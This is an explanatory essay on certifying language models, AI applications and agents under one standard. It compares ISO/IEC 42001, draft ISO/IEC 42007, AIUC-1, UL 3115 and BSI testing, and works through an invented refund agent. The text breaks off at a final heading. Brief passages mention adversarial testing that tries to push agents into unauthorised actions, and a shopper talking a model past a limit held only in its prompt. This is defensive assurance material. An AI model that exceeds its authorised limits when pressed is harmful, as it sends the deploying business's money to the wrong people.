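# Certifying language models, generative foundation models and AI agents under one standard

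## What certification is and what there is to certify

Certification is a statement by an independent body that something meets stated requirements. Familiar examples are the mark on an appliance and the certificate in a supplier's office. International and European standards bodies are now extending the practice to artificial intelligence. A language model generates text in response to text. It belongs to the wider class of generative foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and can produce text, images or code for many purposes. An agent uses such a model to take actions, such as sending an email or paying an invoice. The same model can be part of all of these, which is the main reason for wanting one standard to cover them.

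Guidance on how to set up certification for AI is recent and still in draft. ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024) was a working draft with many notes on points that its drafters still disputed. ISO and IEC, the two organisations that together run the worldwide system of technical standards, released a later draft for public comment in August 2026. The basic vocabulary of certification is older and far more settled.

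### The vocabulary

That vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), which covers kettles and hospitals as well as software. It starts from the *specified requirement*, which is a need or expectation stated in a law, a standard or a technical specification. The *object of conformity assessment*, or object of assessment for short, is whatever the requirements apply to. It can be a product such as a kettle, a service, a design, a set of data, a person or an organisation. This breadth matters for AI because people use one product name for several different things.

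*Conformity assessment* is the demonstration that the object fulfils the requirements. It includes testing, inspection and audit. A test that shows a kettle overheating is still conformity assessment, even though the result is negative. A *scheme* is the set of rules for which objects qualify, which requirements apply and how assessors check them. The *scheme owner* writes and maintains those rules, and can be a government, a trade association or an assessment body.

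The name for the final statement depends on who makes it. When a manufacturer tests its own kettle and announces that the kettle meets the standard, ISO/IEC calls the announcement a *declaration*. *Certification* is the same kind of statement from a third party, a body that is independent of the supplier and has no interest in using the product. An audit by a consultant acting on the supplier's behalf and under its control is still a first-party audit, so hiring an outsider does not by itself turn a declaration into a certificate. A customer who tests before buying is a second party, and the ISO/IEC vocabulary has no special word for that customer's statement.

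*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own AI models and found that seven published quantitative safety results. A developer's report on its own model is not certification, however careful the tests.

*Accreditation* is formal recognition that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of assessment. It applies only to assessors, so a model can be certified but not accredited. *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a report from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system, since it is the check on the assessors themselves.

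*Surveillance* means repeating assessment activities after a certificate is issued to establish whether it should stay valid. If the object no longer meets the requirements, the issuing body can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

### One model, three products

Suppose a developer trains a language model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that other firms' software can call. At this stage the model is a general-purpose tool. One customer might use it to translate contracts and another to write jokes.

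A software firm then adapts it for shops by writing a system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), connecting a search over a retailer's returns policy and adding a filter for abusive language. The result is an application, which the firm sells as a help-desk assistant. When a shopper asks whether worn shoes can be returned, the assistant answers, and a clerk handles any money.

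Later the firm connects the model to two tools, one that looks up orders and one that pays refunds of up to $200, and lets the model decide which to use and when. The product is now an agent, which we'll call the refund agent. All three products use the same weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds, but a mistake by the refund agent can result in a wrong payment as well as wrong text.

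The boundary between an AI model and the rest of an AI system is disputed. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, but found no consistent boundary. For present-day neural networks, they propose that an AI model consists of trained parameters (the weights) and the architecture needed to run them. An AI system would then be one or more models plus an interface to the outside world and the configuration that connects the parts.

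The help-desk assistant's system prompt and returns-policy database belong to the system because neither consists of trained parameters. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that some firms train and attach to a base model, belongs to the model. Filters can belong to either, since some are lists of banned words and others are trained.

By this definition, the help-desk assistant and the refund agent are both systems, and an agent is one kind of application. EU law treats agents in much the same way. According to the European Commission, the AI Act has no separate category for agents. An agent will typically count as an AI system that contains at least one "general-purpose AI model", the Act's term for the general kind of foundation model.

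Commercial usage is looser, and developers often sell weights, filters and a system prompt together as a "model". Sun and colleagues trace the confusion in developers' documentation. OpenAI issued a "Model Card" for GPT-3 but a "System Card" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers product-level safety filtering. An assessor asked by a developer to certify "the model" must first find out what the package contains.

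*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agents. It included only products that work with little supervision, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls of their own, change something outside the conversation and adapt to new tasks. The refund agent would probably fail on adaptability, since it does little besides refunds. Excluding it makes sense in a survey of general-purpose agents, but a certification scheme with the same criteria would miss narrow business agents that handle other people's money. For certification, it is better to define an agent more widely, as an AI system in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools over several steps.

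Agent tools that act, by changing something rather than only reading it, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads over sixteen months, according to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,436 tools.

Three parties typically stand behind a product like the refund agent:

| Party | What it controls | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, weights, and whatever runs behind the API | The language model |
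| Application builder | System prompt, filters, tools, choice of model | The software firm's prompt, policy search and two tools |
| Deploying organisation | Its own data, user permissions, rules on human approval | The retailer's order records, its returns policy, and when a clerk must approve a refund |

Each party sees little of what the others do. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed depend on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software company HubSpot, runs only on OpenAI models, which the platform picks automatically. The business customer fills in prompt templates and decides whether actions need approval, but cannot inspect the model. HubSpot cannot foresee every use. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent is simpler in this respect because one company controls both the model and the software around it, though that company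 has little control over the outside tools and websites the agent uses.

Legal responsibility can follow the same divisions. Sun and colleagues describe the case of AlienChat, a Chinese chat application whose two developers were convicted by a Shanghai court in September 2025 over obscene material. The court faulted the application's developers rather than the underlying model, because the parts around the model had led it to produce the material. A certifier therefore can't rely on good results for a model alone to establish how the refund agent behaves. An assessment of the agent also depends on the model, whose maker may have taken no part in the assessment.

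### Why a kettle is easier

An assessor of generative models cannot rely on any of the properties that help in certifying a kettle or conventional software. A kettle does one job, works much the same way each time, and is built like the one tested in the laboratory. Conventional software is messier but still manageable. An ordinary refund calculator, for example, returns the same sum whenever it is given the same order and the same rules. Its specification lists its functions, and each release can carry a version number.

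A model asked the same question twice will usually word its answers differently, in part because the software draws each next word at random from the likelier candidates. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how far this variation extends to agents' actions. Six models each made ten attempts at each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email, looking up the sender and booking a meeting. The simulated tools always returned the same result for the same input, so any difference between runs came from the model.

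On a scale where 1 means identical runs, consistency was 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the details passed to them. The final written answers matched exactly less than 5% of the time. The models tested were from an older generation, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Consistent tool choice was associated with success, while variation in the details made no measurable difference and was often as minor as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. It would be rash to assume such variation is harmless for the refund agent, where one of the details is the amount to pay.

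Answers can vary between runs even with the randomness switched off. Developers do this by setting the "temperature", which governs how much chance enters the choice of words, to zero. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero gave 80 different answers. They differed because of how the servers group requests into batches. Software that removes this effect made all 1,000 answers identical, so whoever runs the servers can make answers repeatable. In the refund agent example, that is not the firm that built the agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which draws on 60,000 agent runs, reports that variation between runs never fell at temperature zero and sometimes rose.

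The uses of these systems are open-ended. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which the European Commission quotes, requires competence at "a wide range of distinct tasks". The 2024 ISO/IEC draft calls for each scheme to specify the system's intended use. It also lists 25 properties that a scheme might assess, from accuracy to verifiability. One of its drafting notes records a complaint that evaluating all of them would be nearly impossible, along with the response that scheme owners can choose a few.

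A narrow product avoids only part of this difficulty. Shoppers can type anything into the refund agent, and vague requests make behaviour less consistent. In Yagubyan's tests, the details passed to tools scored 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks, compared with 0.72 on the rest.

The product also changes after release. A developer can alter the weights, the filters or the routing, which decides which of several models answers a request, without changing the product's name. The Chinese company DeepSeek has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of a model since May 2024, as Abraham and Bucknall note. DeepSeek recorded such upgrades in a public changelog, but other changes come without notice. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 model services over more than four months, which found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. All but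 three involved models whose weights anyone can download, where customers might have expected more stability. The response itself gives customers no sign of a change, as *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) points out.

Ordinary software changes too, but its users can usually find out which version they are running. None of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model in service is the one described in the safety documents. If an assessor tested the refund agent in March, neither the assessor nor the firm that built the agent could prove in June that the same model was still in use. A certificate for such a product needs rules about which changes require a new assessment.

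### Who wants a certificate, and what it does not promise

Demand comes first from buyers. The retailer in the example cannot examine the model and may have no staff who could test the agent, so it would like a verdict it can compare across suppliers. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), written by an international group of specialists in AI, standards and auditing, explains why others want certification. Developers want to know what the limits are before they build. Governments want help with checking, because neither markets nor regulators can yet verify AI products at the scale companies deploy them. The group also describes the EU's AI Act as depending on a working certification industry. An insurer pricing the risk of mistaken refunds could clearly use independent evidence too.

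Buyers who want certificates in general may not ask their suppliers for them. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute group judged market demand to be limited, and warned that certifiers will not invest in methods and training until they expect customers.

A certificate also provides less assurance than the everyday sense of the word suggests. It provides assurance that the object has met the stated requirements, but according to ISO/IEC, this is not in itself a contractual or other legal guarantee. The assurance also covers only those requirements. If the only requirement is that the refund agent must never pay more than $200, a certified agent can still repeatedly pay $200 to the wrong person. A requirement on wrong payments would help, but it would have to allow some rate of error, because no finite number of tests can rule out a failure in a product whose behaviour varies from run to run.

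## Choosing what the certificate attests

A retailer thinking of buying the refund agent could ask for two different certificates. A management-system certificate would mean that the software firm has a procedure for approving new model versions, that someone is responsible for incidents and that staff follow the rules. A product certificate would mean that testers had tried to make the agent pay refunds it should refuse, and that it had failed no more often than the scheme allows. A scheme owner has to choose one of these, or a mix of them, before writing any requirements.

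### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the international standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to set and pursue objectives. To earn a certificate, an organisation assesses the risks of the AI it builds or uses, chooses controls to reduce them and keeps checking whether the controls work. Auditors look for evidence that the organisation does this. Under the general ISO rules for certifying management systems, a certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year.

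Suppose the software firm behind the refund agent applies for certification. The auditor asks how the firm decides to move the agent to a new model, and the firm produces a written procedure, a test report and a manager's signature. These documents are good evidence about the procedure, but the firm chose the pass mark in the test report. If it decided that one misdirected refund in 200 was tolerable and recorded its reasons, its management system could meet the standard while the agent sent five of its 1,000 daily refunds to the wrong person. The auditor can check how the firm picked its model supplier, but does not test the supplier's model.

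Certifying the organisation still has advantages. One audit covers every product within the scope the organisation has chosen, and the certificate does not lapse each time a developer updates a model. An auditor can also learn things that no test of a finished product would reveal, such as whether anyone reads the incident reports.

In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), the auditing firm Schellman recommends ISO/IEC 42001 for governance across an organisation and a separate assessment for particular agents. Schellman has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells those agent assessments. The distinction is still sound, because a buyer who sees "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a product page learns something about the seller's governance but very little about the product.

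### The dispute over combining the two

A June 2024 working draft of what is now ISO/IEC 42007 suggested that a scheme could certify both the AI system, as a product, and the organisation, under ISO/IEC 42001, instead of choosing between them. The draft called this "joint certification". The ISO/IEC drafters recorded four reactions from colleagues in conformity assessment, who disagreed about the approach as well as the name.

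Supporters thought the two certificates together gave the strongest grounds for trust. A product certification body would assess the AI system, and a management-system certification body would assess the organisation that develops, provides or uses it. The two bodies work in separate professions under separate ISO rules, so using both would also bring in two sets of skills.

Other commentators replied that the idea was not new, because many long-established product schemes already include checks on how the manufacturer runs its business, and that a new label would only confuse the market. The drafters answered that such schemes may just accept a factory's management certificate, whereas joint certification would have assessors closely examine the ISO/IEC 42001 controls while they evaluate the product. For the refund agent, assessors would find out whether the software firm followed its own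 approval procedure for the model now in service, rather than just file a copy of the firm's certificate. The drafters have a point, although a product scheme could require the same check without a new label.

Some commentators rejected any reliance on management systems. They argued that an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so the result may fall short of what outsiders would accept, and that a scheme should concentrate on the AI system. The tolerance of one wrong refund in 200 is an example. The objection seems decisive against a management certificate on its own. It has less force when the certificate is combined with product requirements, because these set a pass mark that the firm cannot lower.

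The remaining complaint was that the framework gave ISO/IEC 42001 too prominent a place. The critics were thinking of the EU's AI Act and the request for European standards to support it. They feared that including joint certification would make the guidance less flexible. The drafters pointed out that many countries have no AI rules, and that the first schemes to use the guidance would probably be voluntary.

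None of the four reactions addresses *whose* management system a scheme should examine. One paragraph of the draft applies the management requirements to the user of the AI system, while another extends them to organisations that develop or provide it. In the refund example, a scheme could examine the model developer, the software firm or the retailer. A certificate for the retailer's management would be little help to someone worried about how the developer handles model updates.

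Drafting has progressed since 2024 but is not finished. ISO lists the document as a Draft International Standard in its enquiry phase, when national standards bodies comment and vote. The listing by DIN, the German standards body, *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), gave 3 November 2026 as the end of the public comment period. Until ISO and IEC publish the final text, nobody can cite the standard to settle the argument. It will be guidance for people who write schemes, so a supplier that advertises "ISO/IEC 42007 certification" for a model will have misunderstood it.

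### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

Private schemes already exist, ahead of the guidance. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents, which *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* dates to 2025. Its owner is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American startup that also insures agents. AIUC's fullest account of the standard is its *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The company attached the complete requirements and controls, as released on 15 July 2026.

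AIUC-1 applies to "identified agentic systems", meaning particular agents as a company has set them up, with their tools and permissions. The requirements contain no definition of an agent. The assessment starts with scoping, which means choosing which of a company's agents to include. According to Schellman, a company with several agents usually begins with the riskiest. A certificate for one agent is therefore not evidence about the seller's other agents.

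The July release lists 53 numbered requirements. AIUC has retired two of them by merging them into others, which leaves 51 in force:

| Area | Requirements in force | An example that matters for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authorised privileges |
| Safety | 12 | Have outside experts test for harmful outputs |
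| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name the person who approves each kind of system change |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks |

Secondary accounts give other numbers. Aguardic, a compliance-software vendor, reports 49 requirements. Cabahu's *axigetik*, a listing for an AIUC-1 support service, gives 51 requirements with 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional.

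The figure of 51 matches the July release, but the figure of 130 does not. The requirements in force have roughly 120 controls that AIUC labels "shoulds" and 65 that it labels "mays". The 130 may come from an earlier version, or from AIUC's separate list of evidence, in which one item can cover several controls. AIUC marks mandatory controls in its public registry, so anyone who needs the exact current number can get it there.

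AIUC treats some whole requirements as optional, including flagging high-risk outputs for human review, letting users intervene in real time, and running a quality management system. Other requirements are compulsory but include supplementary controls that an applicant may leave out.

AIUC's worked example is an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The applicant shows how it authorises and validates tool use, what rate or transaction limits apply, and that it records each tool call. Testers then try to make the agent take unauthorised actions, access restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplementary control, so the agent could be certified even if nobody approved its refunds. The company deploying the agent, not the assessor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

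External auditors with AIUC-1 accreditation check the controls. AIUC runs the technical tests, reviews the auditors' material and then issues the certificate, which creates evident conflicts of interest. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that its auditors must review production code, configuration and logs, and that an agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts before it passes. The July release does not specify a number of tests. Some accounts repeat a figure of "more than 2,000" risk scenarios, but according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, this describes only the certificate that the automation company UiPath obtained in March 2026, not a minimum that every holder has met.

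According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a certificate holder, the certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if technical tests take place at least every three months. Six of the standard's requirements call for outside testing at least quarterly, covering adversarial attacks, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, risks that the customer has defined, hallucinations (confident false statements) and tool calls. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that lists AIUC-1 certificates in its registry, also describes quarterly attack testing, with a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls. Quarterly testing may still be too infrequent, because a model can change overnight.

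AIUC also revises the standard every quarter. That helps it keep up with new attacks, but the text can change three or four times during the life of one certificate. Two agents with the same badge may have met different requirements, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which release each was certified against, as well as the date.

AIUC-1 is weakest on the model underneath the agent. For the two requirements on society, which concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the main control is a set of test results from the model's own developer. Applicants can add their own filters, but don't have to. For the most serious risks, the certificate therefore rests on what ISO/IEC would call a first-party assessment. An assessment of the refund agent's tools and limits is poor evidence about what the model could do if others used it, just as good results for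 a model don't show that an agent built on it will also do well.

In October 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, announced a joint assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of accountant's report on how a service company protects its customers' data, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). This is close to the joint certification that the ISO/IEC drafters had in mind, except that the organisational half is SOC 2 rather than ISO/IEC 42001. That difference lends some support to those who wanted the guidance to leave the organisational half open.

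### UL 3115 and BSI's tests of adapted models

UL Solutions, an American company best known for testing electrical goods, offers a product certificate that is not limited to agents. It assesses AI products against UL 3115, which it calls an outline of investigation, a type of document it writes where no full standard exists. Its *Service Terms* (2026) for AI safety certificates set out the general conditions but do not mention UL 3115 by number.

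The object of certification is a piece of software or another digital product. UL Solutions can ask for design documents, development procedures, a code review and demonstrations of how the product performs. If the customer has subcontracted part of the design or development, it must direct the subcontractors to cooperate too. That requirement is reasonable for a factory and its parts suppliers, but a small software firm probably couldn't get a large model developer to comply.

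A certificate lasts three years, with surveillance every year. The surveillance is meant to confirm that the customer has adequate *processes* for keeping the product in conformity, so the yearly check on a product certificate is largely a check on the organisation. This supports the commentators who told the ISO/IEC drafters that product schemes already work this way. The customer must report every change to the product, and UL Solutions then decides whether to reassess it. An unreported change invalidates the certificate. Read strictly, this would require the refund agent's customer to report every edit to the system prompt, but a change that the model developer made without telling anyone would still go unreported.

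The terms also limit what a holder may claim. The certificate does not cover other products that incorporate the certified one, so the refund agent would not be certified just because its model was. The holder's advertising may not imply that UL Solutions is "endorsing or certifying the Product". This restriction is odd for a certificate, but it fits the narrow claim that the product met certain requirements when UL Solutions assessed it.

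BSI, the British standards and certification company, offers a narrower service. Its *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models* describes technical testing for companies that have adapted a language model to their own use. BSI tests the outputs against measurable criteria to judge whether they are accurate, relevant, safe and reliable. The service suits products like the help-desk assistant. It is new, and Singal (2026) reported its launch in October in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*.

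BSI calls this service an assessment, not certification. It announces no validity period or interval for repeat tests, so a good result is best read as a finding about one version on one occasion. BSI also audits operational controls for AIUC-1, as its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* explains. Three national accreditation bodies have accredited it to certify organisations under ISO/IEC 42001. A supplier could therefore show a buyer three documents from BSI, each about something different.

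### What each scheme leaves out

| Scheme | Object | Main evidence | Validity | Repeat checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's AI management system | Audit of policies, risk assessments and records | Three years | Surveillance audit at least yearly; no product tests required |
| AIUC-1 | A named agent as deployed | Audit of controls, plus technical tests | 12 months | Tests at least every three months; yearly audit |
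| UL 3115 | A software or other digital product | Documents, code review and demonstrations | Three years | Yearly surveillance; further assessment after changes if UL Solutions requires it |
| BSI's assessment | A language model that the client has adapted | Technical tests of outputs | None announced | None announced |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover individual products. AIUC-1 does not cover the foundation model as a product in its own right, and probably does not cover the help-desk assistant either, although its requirements on hallucinations and harmful outputs would suit the assistant well. BSI's service is for models that somebody has already adapted, and its focus on outputs makes it a poor fit for an agent whose worst mistakes are wrong payments. UL Solutions has the broadest definition of the four. A model, an application and an agent could each count as a digital product, but each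 would need its own certificate. Other schemes are narrower, such as that of HITRUST, an American certification organisation, which certifies AI systems for security only.

There is no public sign that any general-purpose frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) holds a product certificate. The companies that have publicized their AIUC-1 certificates sell agents and applications. They include UiPath, the customer-service company Intercom for its Fin agent, and the voice-AI company ElevenLabs. The accounting-software company BlackLine joined them in November 2026, describing itself as the first "agentic financial operations platform" to qualify (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). UL Solutions' terms seem broad enough to allow a frontier model to be certified, and a developer could hold a certificate without advertising it, though that would be surprising.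 An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a developer's management system rather than its models.

If one standard covers models, applications and agents, its certificate should attest to the product. Buyers want to know about the product, and only product requirements can set a pass mark that the supplier cannot adjust. But tests alone are not enough, because the product can change after it passes, so the scheme also needs requirements on how the supplier controls changes, keeps records and responds to incidents. AIUC-1 and UL Solutions both use some mix of product and supplier requirements.

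An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could then serve as evidence for those process requirements and save the supplier a second audit. The 2024 ISO/IEC draft also allowed scheme owners to consider a certified management system when deciding how deeply to evaluate the product. A well-run firm can still build a refund agent that pays the wrong person, so it would be a mistake if evaluators made fewer attempts to trigger a wrong payment because the firm was certified.

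## Describing exactly which system is assessed

A product certificate applies to one object, so its meaning depends on what the description of that object includes. Suppose the software firm's application form calls the refund agent "a customer-service assistant", and the assessors test it without its payment tool. They will find no wrong payments, because the agent can't make any. The result would be true but useless to the retailer, because its copy of the agent can make payments.

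A boundary can also be too wide. If the description includes the training of the underlying model, the assessors have to examine the work of a developer that has no contract with them and may not reply. The software firm could then fail to get a certificate even if its own agent works well.

Applicants have an incentive to leave out the difficult parts of a system. According to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, vendors can choose which tools, data flows and deployment setting an AIUC-1 audit covers. The article advises buyers to ask for these details and for the model versions, because a certificate with a scope as vague as "the agent" usually won't cover what the buyer uses.

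### What a description needs

Under the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007, the scheme owner should set up a process for identifying each AI system unambiguously. The owner can name the eligible systems or let applicants describe their own within set parameters. A scheme for models, applications and agents would need applicants' descriptions, since no owner could list every product in advance.

ISO/IEC lists what the process should identify: the system's objectives, intended use, life-cycle stages, inputs, outputs, the properties under assessment and any link to a management system. The list includes components only for schemes that allow components to be assessed separately. It has no entry for system prompts, memory, tools or permissions, so a scheme that covers agents has to add them. The list may have changed since the 2024 text, because that text had 38 pages and the August 2026 ISO/IEC draft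 has 24.

**Model and version.** Developers reuse product names, so the description should give the most specific version name available, the date, settings such as temperature, and how the application accesses the model. If the developer's service sends some requests to a different model, the description should name that model too. This entry should also state that the information comes from the developer, since outsiders can rarely check it.

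The software firm may not want to publish its system prompt, because it could help attackers and competitors. The assessors can keep the full text and print only a version number and a hash on the certificate. A hash is a short code computed from the text, and it changes if anyone edits a single character.

A reader needs to know what each filter blocks, whether the developer or the application builder runs it, and whether a customer can switch it off. An agent with its filters off is a different configuration and needs its own test results.

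**Retrieval data** are the documents the system searches before it answers. If the retailer extends its returns period from 30 days to 60, the agent will start paying refunds it used to refuse, even though the model and prompt are the same. The description should identify the collection, its date and the people who can edit it.

Some agents keep information from one conversation and use it in later ones. Such an agent may treat its thousandth customer differently from its first, and testers who start every test with an empty memory would miss the difference.

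The description of an agent's tools and permissions should state what each limit applies to and which component enforces it. For example, "a refund tool with a $200 limit" leaves both unclear. If the limit applies to each payment, the agent can pay $200 twice on the same order. If the limit exists only in the system prompt, a persistent shopper may get the model to exceed it, whereas a limit in the payment software holds whatever the model writes.

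**Intended use, excluded uses and users.** In the definition ISO/IEC quotes, intended use means the purposes for which a system is "designed, trained, and tested". It can account for users' competence, including that of children, older people and people with little computer experience. It can also set limits outside which the system is not meant to work.

Exclusions need some scrutiny, because an applicant can use them to keep whatever its product does badly out of the assessment. It is reasonable to exclude refunds above $200 if the payment software blocks them, but not "fraudulent requests", because the retailer cannot stop people from making them and they are one of its main reasons for wanting a certificate.

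The draft lists seven life-cycle stages, from inception through design, testing, deployment and operation to re-evaluation and retirement. ISO/IEC expects the certificate to list the stages that the assessment covered. A buyer would learn little about an agent already in service from a certificate for the design stage alone.

### The proposal to standardise descriptions

ISO and IEC are considering a separate standard for describing AI systems, the *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* (proposal ISO/IEC NP 26741). According to the proposal, without a common framework, descriptions differ in structure, terminology and level of detail. Assessors then have trouble planning their work, deciding which requirements apply and comparing results across schemes and countries, and suppliers do not know which characteristics they have to document. One assessor might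 treat the refund agent as a chatbot and another as payment software, and their certificates would have little in common.

The proposed standard would require a system description to contain a minimum set of elements and would allow optional ones. It would cover system boundaries, intended purpose and operating context, but only for the AI-specific part of the description, and would not cover assessment procedures. ISO/IEC presents it as a complement to ISO/IEC 42007, which does not define how to describe the object of assessment. The proposal's reasons for the standard include adaptive behaviour, probabilistic outputs and interactions between models, data and software. They do not include tools or permissions, so it is unclear whether the minimum set would be sufficient for agents.

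"NP" stands for new work item proposal, which national standards bodies vote on to decide whether to start the work. Voting closed on 16 July 2026, but the project's listing at ISO/IEC stage 10.60, "close of voting", doesn't include the result. Even if the vote was favourable, a committee would still have to write the standard, so anyone setting up a scheme now needs their own template.

### The refund agent, described in full

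The table below is a full description of the refund agent, with invented details.

| Item | Entry in the description |
|---|---|
| Product | Refund agent, release 2.3, as configured for one retailer's US online shop on 1 October 2026 |
| Model | One general-purpose model from an outside developer, through its API; dated version name and temperature on file; version information from the developer, with no independent confirmation |
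| System prompt | Version 14; full text with the assessors, hash on the certificate |
| Input filters | A word list for abusive language and a trained filter for attempts to override the agent's instructions; the software firm runs both, and the retailer cannot switch them off |
| Output filter | A check for other customers' personal data, run by the software firm |
| Retrieval data | The retailer's returns-policy database, copy of 1 October 2026; the agent can only read it, and two named managers can edit it |
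| Memory | The current conversation only |
| Tools | Order lookup; refund payment |
| Permissions | Can read any order in the shop's records; can refund up to $200 in total per order, to the original card or a gift-card account; the payment software enforces the limit |
| Human approval | None for refunds up to $200; a clerk handles anything larger |
| Intended use | Questions about returns, and refunds on orders from this shop |
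| Excluded uses | Business accounts, refunds above $200, languages other than English |
| Users | Any member of the public who opens the shop's website, including children and people who try to cheat |
| Life-cycle stages | Testing before release, deployment and operation; not the training of the model |

According to the permissions entry, the agent can read every order and pay into an account other than the original card, so if it misidentifies a shopper, it could send money to a stranger. A description that mentioned only "order lookup and refunds" would have hidden this risk from both the assessors and the buyer.

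Few buyers will read the full table before they look at the certificate, so the scope statement on the certificate has to include the main facts. A misleading version might run as follows:

> The refund agent, an AI customer-service solution built on a leading model, meets the scheme's requirements for safe and reliable AI.

A second retailer could read this and assume that its own copy qualifies, even with a different prompt and a limit of $1,000. It could also conclude that the model itself had passed. The certificate should carry something closer to this:

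> This certificate covers release 2.3 of the refund agent, as configured for the named retailer's US online shop on 1 October 2026. The agent answers questions in English about returns and pays refunds of up to $200 per order without human approval. It uses the model version, system prompt, filters, policy database and two tools listed in the annex. The certificate does not cover the model on its own, other configurations of the agent, business accounts, larger refunds or other languages. The model's developer supplied the version information, which the assessors could not confirm.

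The last sentence is awkward for the software firm, which might prefer to leave it out. A scheme should require it anyway, because the buyer has no other way to learn that part of the description depends on the developer's word.

An annex to the 2024 draft lists 15 elements that a scheme can include in its certificates. Two describe the system: its name and unique identification, and its purpose, intended users and intended uses, along with any that are not intended. The others include the scheme, the requirements and their publication dates, the issuing body, the period of validity and the accreditation status of the assessors. They also include the deadline for the next assessment needed to keep the certificate valid, which is useful because a buyer can check it without asking the supplier.

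A certificate could contain all 15 elements and still not state that the refund agent can make payments. The scheme owner should therefore publish the full description as an annex to the certificate, replacing any confidential text with hashes.

### Two cases in which the boundary mattered

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of how AI products answer voters' questions. The testers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. Claude did worst, with errors in about one answer in three, compared with one in ten for ChatGPT.

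NPR reported in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026) that Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had obtained comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible because some of its election safeguards are outside the model. Its *Election safeguards update* describes a banner that directs users to a nonpartisan voting resource, and a web search that can find recent information when enabled. Without search, the model relies on training data that ends at a fixed date. A program that calls the model through the API could easily lack both the banner and the search.

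Anthropic had also treated its chatbot and API differently before. According to Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*, the company said in response to an earlier test that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first and that it hoped to improve the API version later.

Still, if the nonprofit's comparison was sound, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate, and voters who used the website got answers that were no more accurate. Separate error rates for the website and the API, with the number of questions asked through each, would help settle this. A certificate for "Claude" that doesn't say which was tested would leave the same dispute open. The refund agent reaches its model through an API, so a good score for the developer's own chatbot would be evidence about a different product.

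The election test is also a reason to list languages in the description. Gardner reported that 32% of voting questions in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. An assessor who tested only in English would have missed most of that problem.

The second case concerns models of the same class with different safeguards. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which were to use it to secure their software. On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

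A certificate for "Mythos-class models" would not distinguish the restricted model from the general release, which differ in who can use them and in which model answers. Results for the restricted model may overstate what the general release can do, because a weaker model handles some of the general release's requests. They may also understate the chance of misuse, because the restricted model's users are a selected group. Developers who build on the general release need to know which requests go to the weaker model and to test some of them.

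### What an application can reuse from the model's assessment

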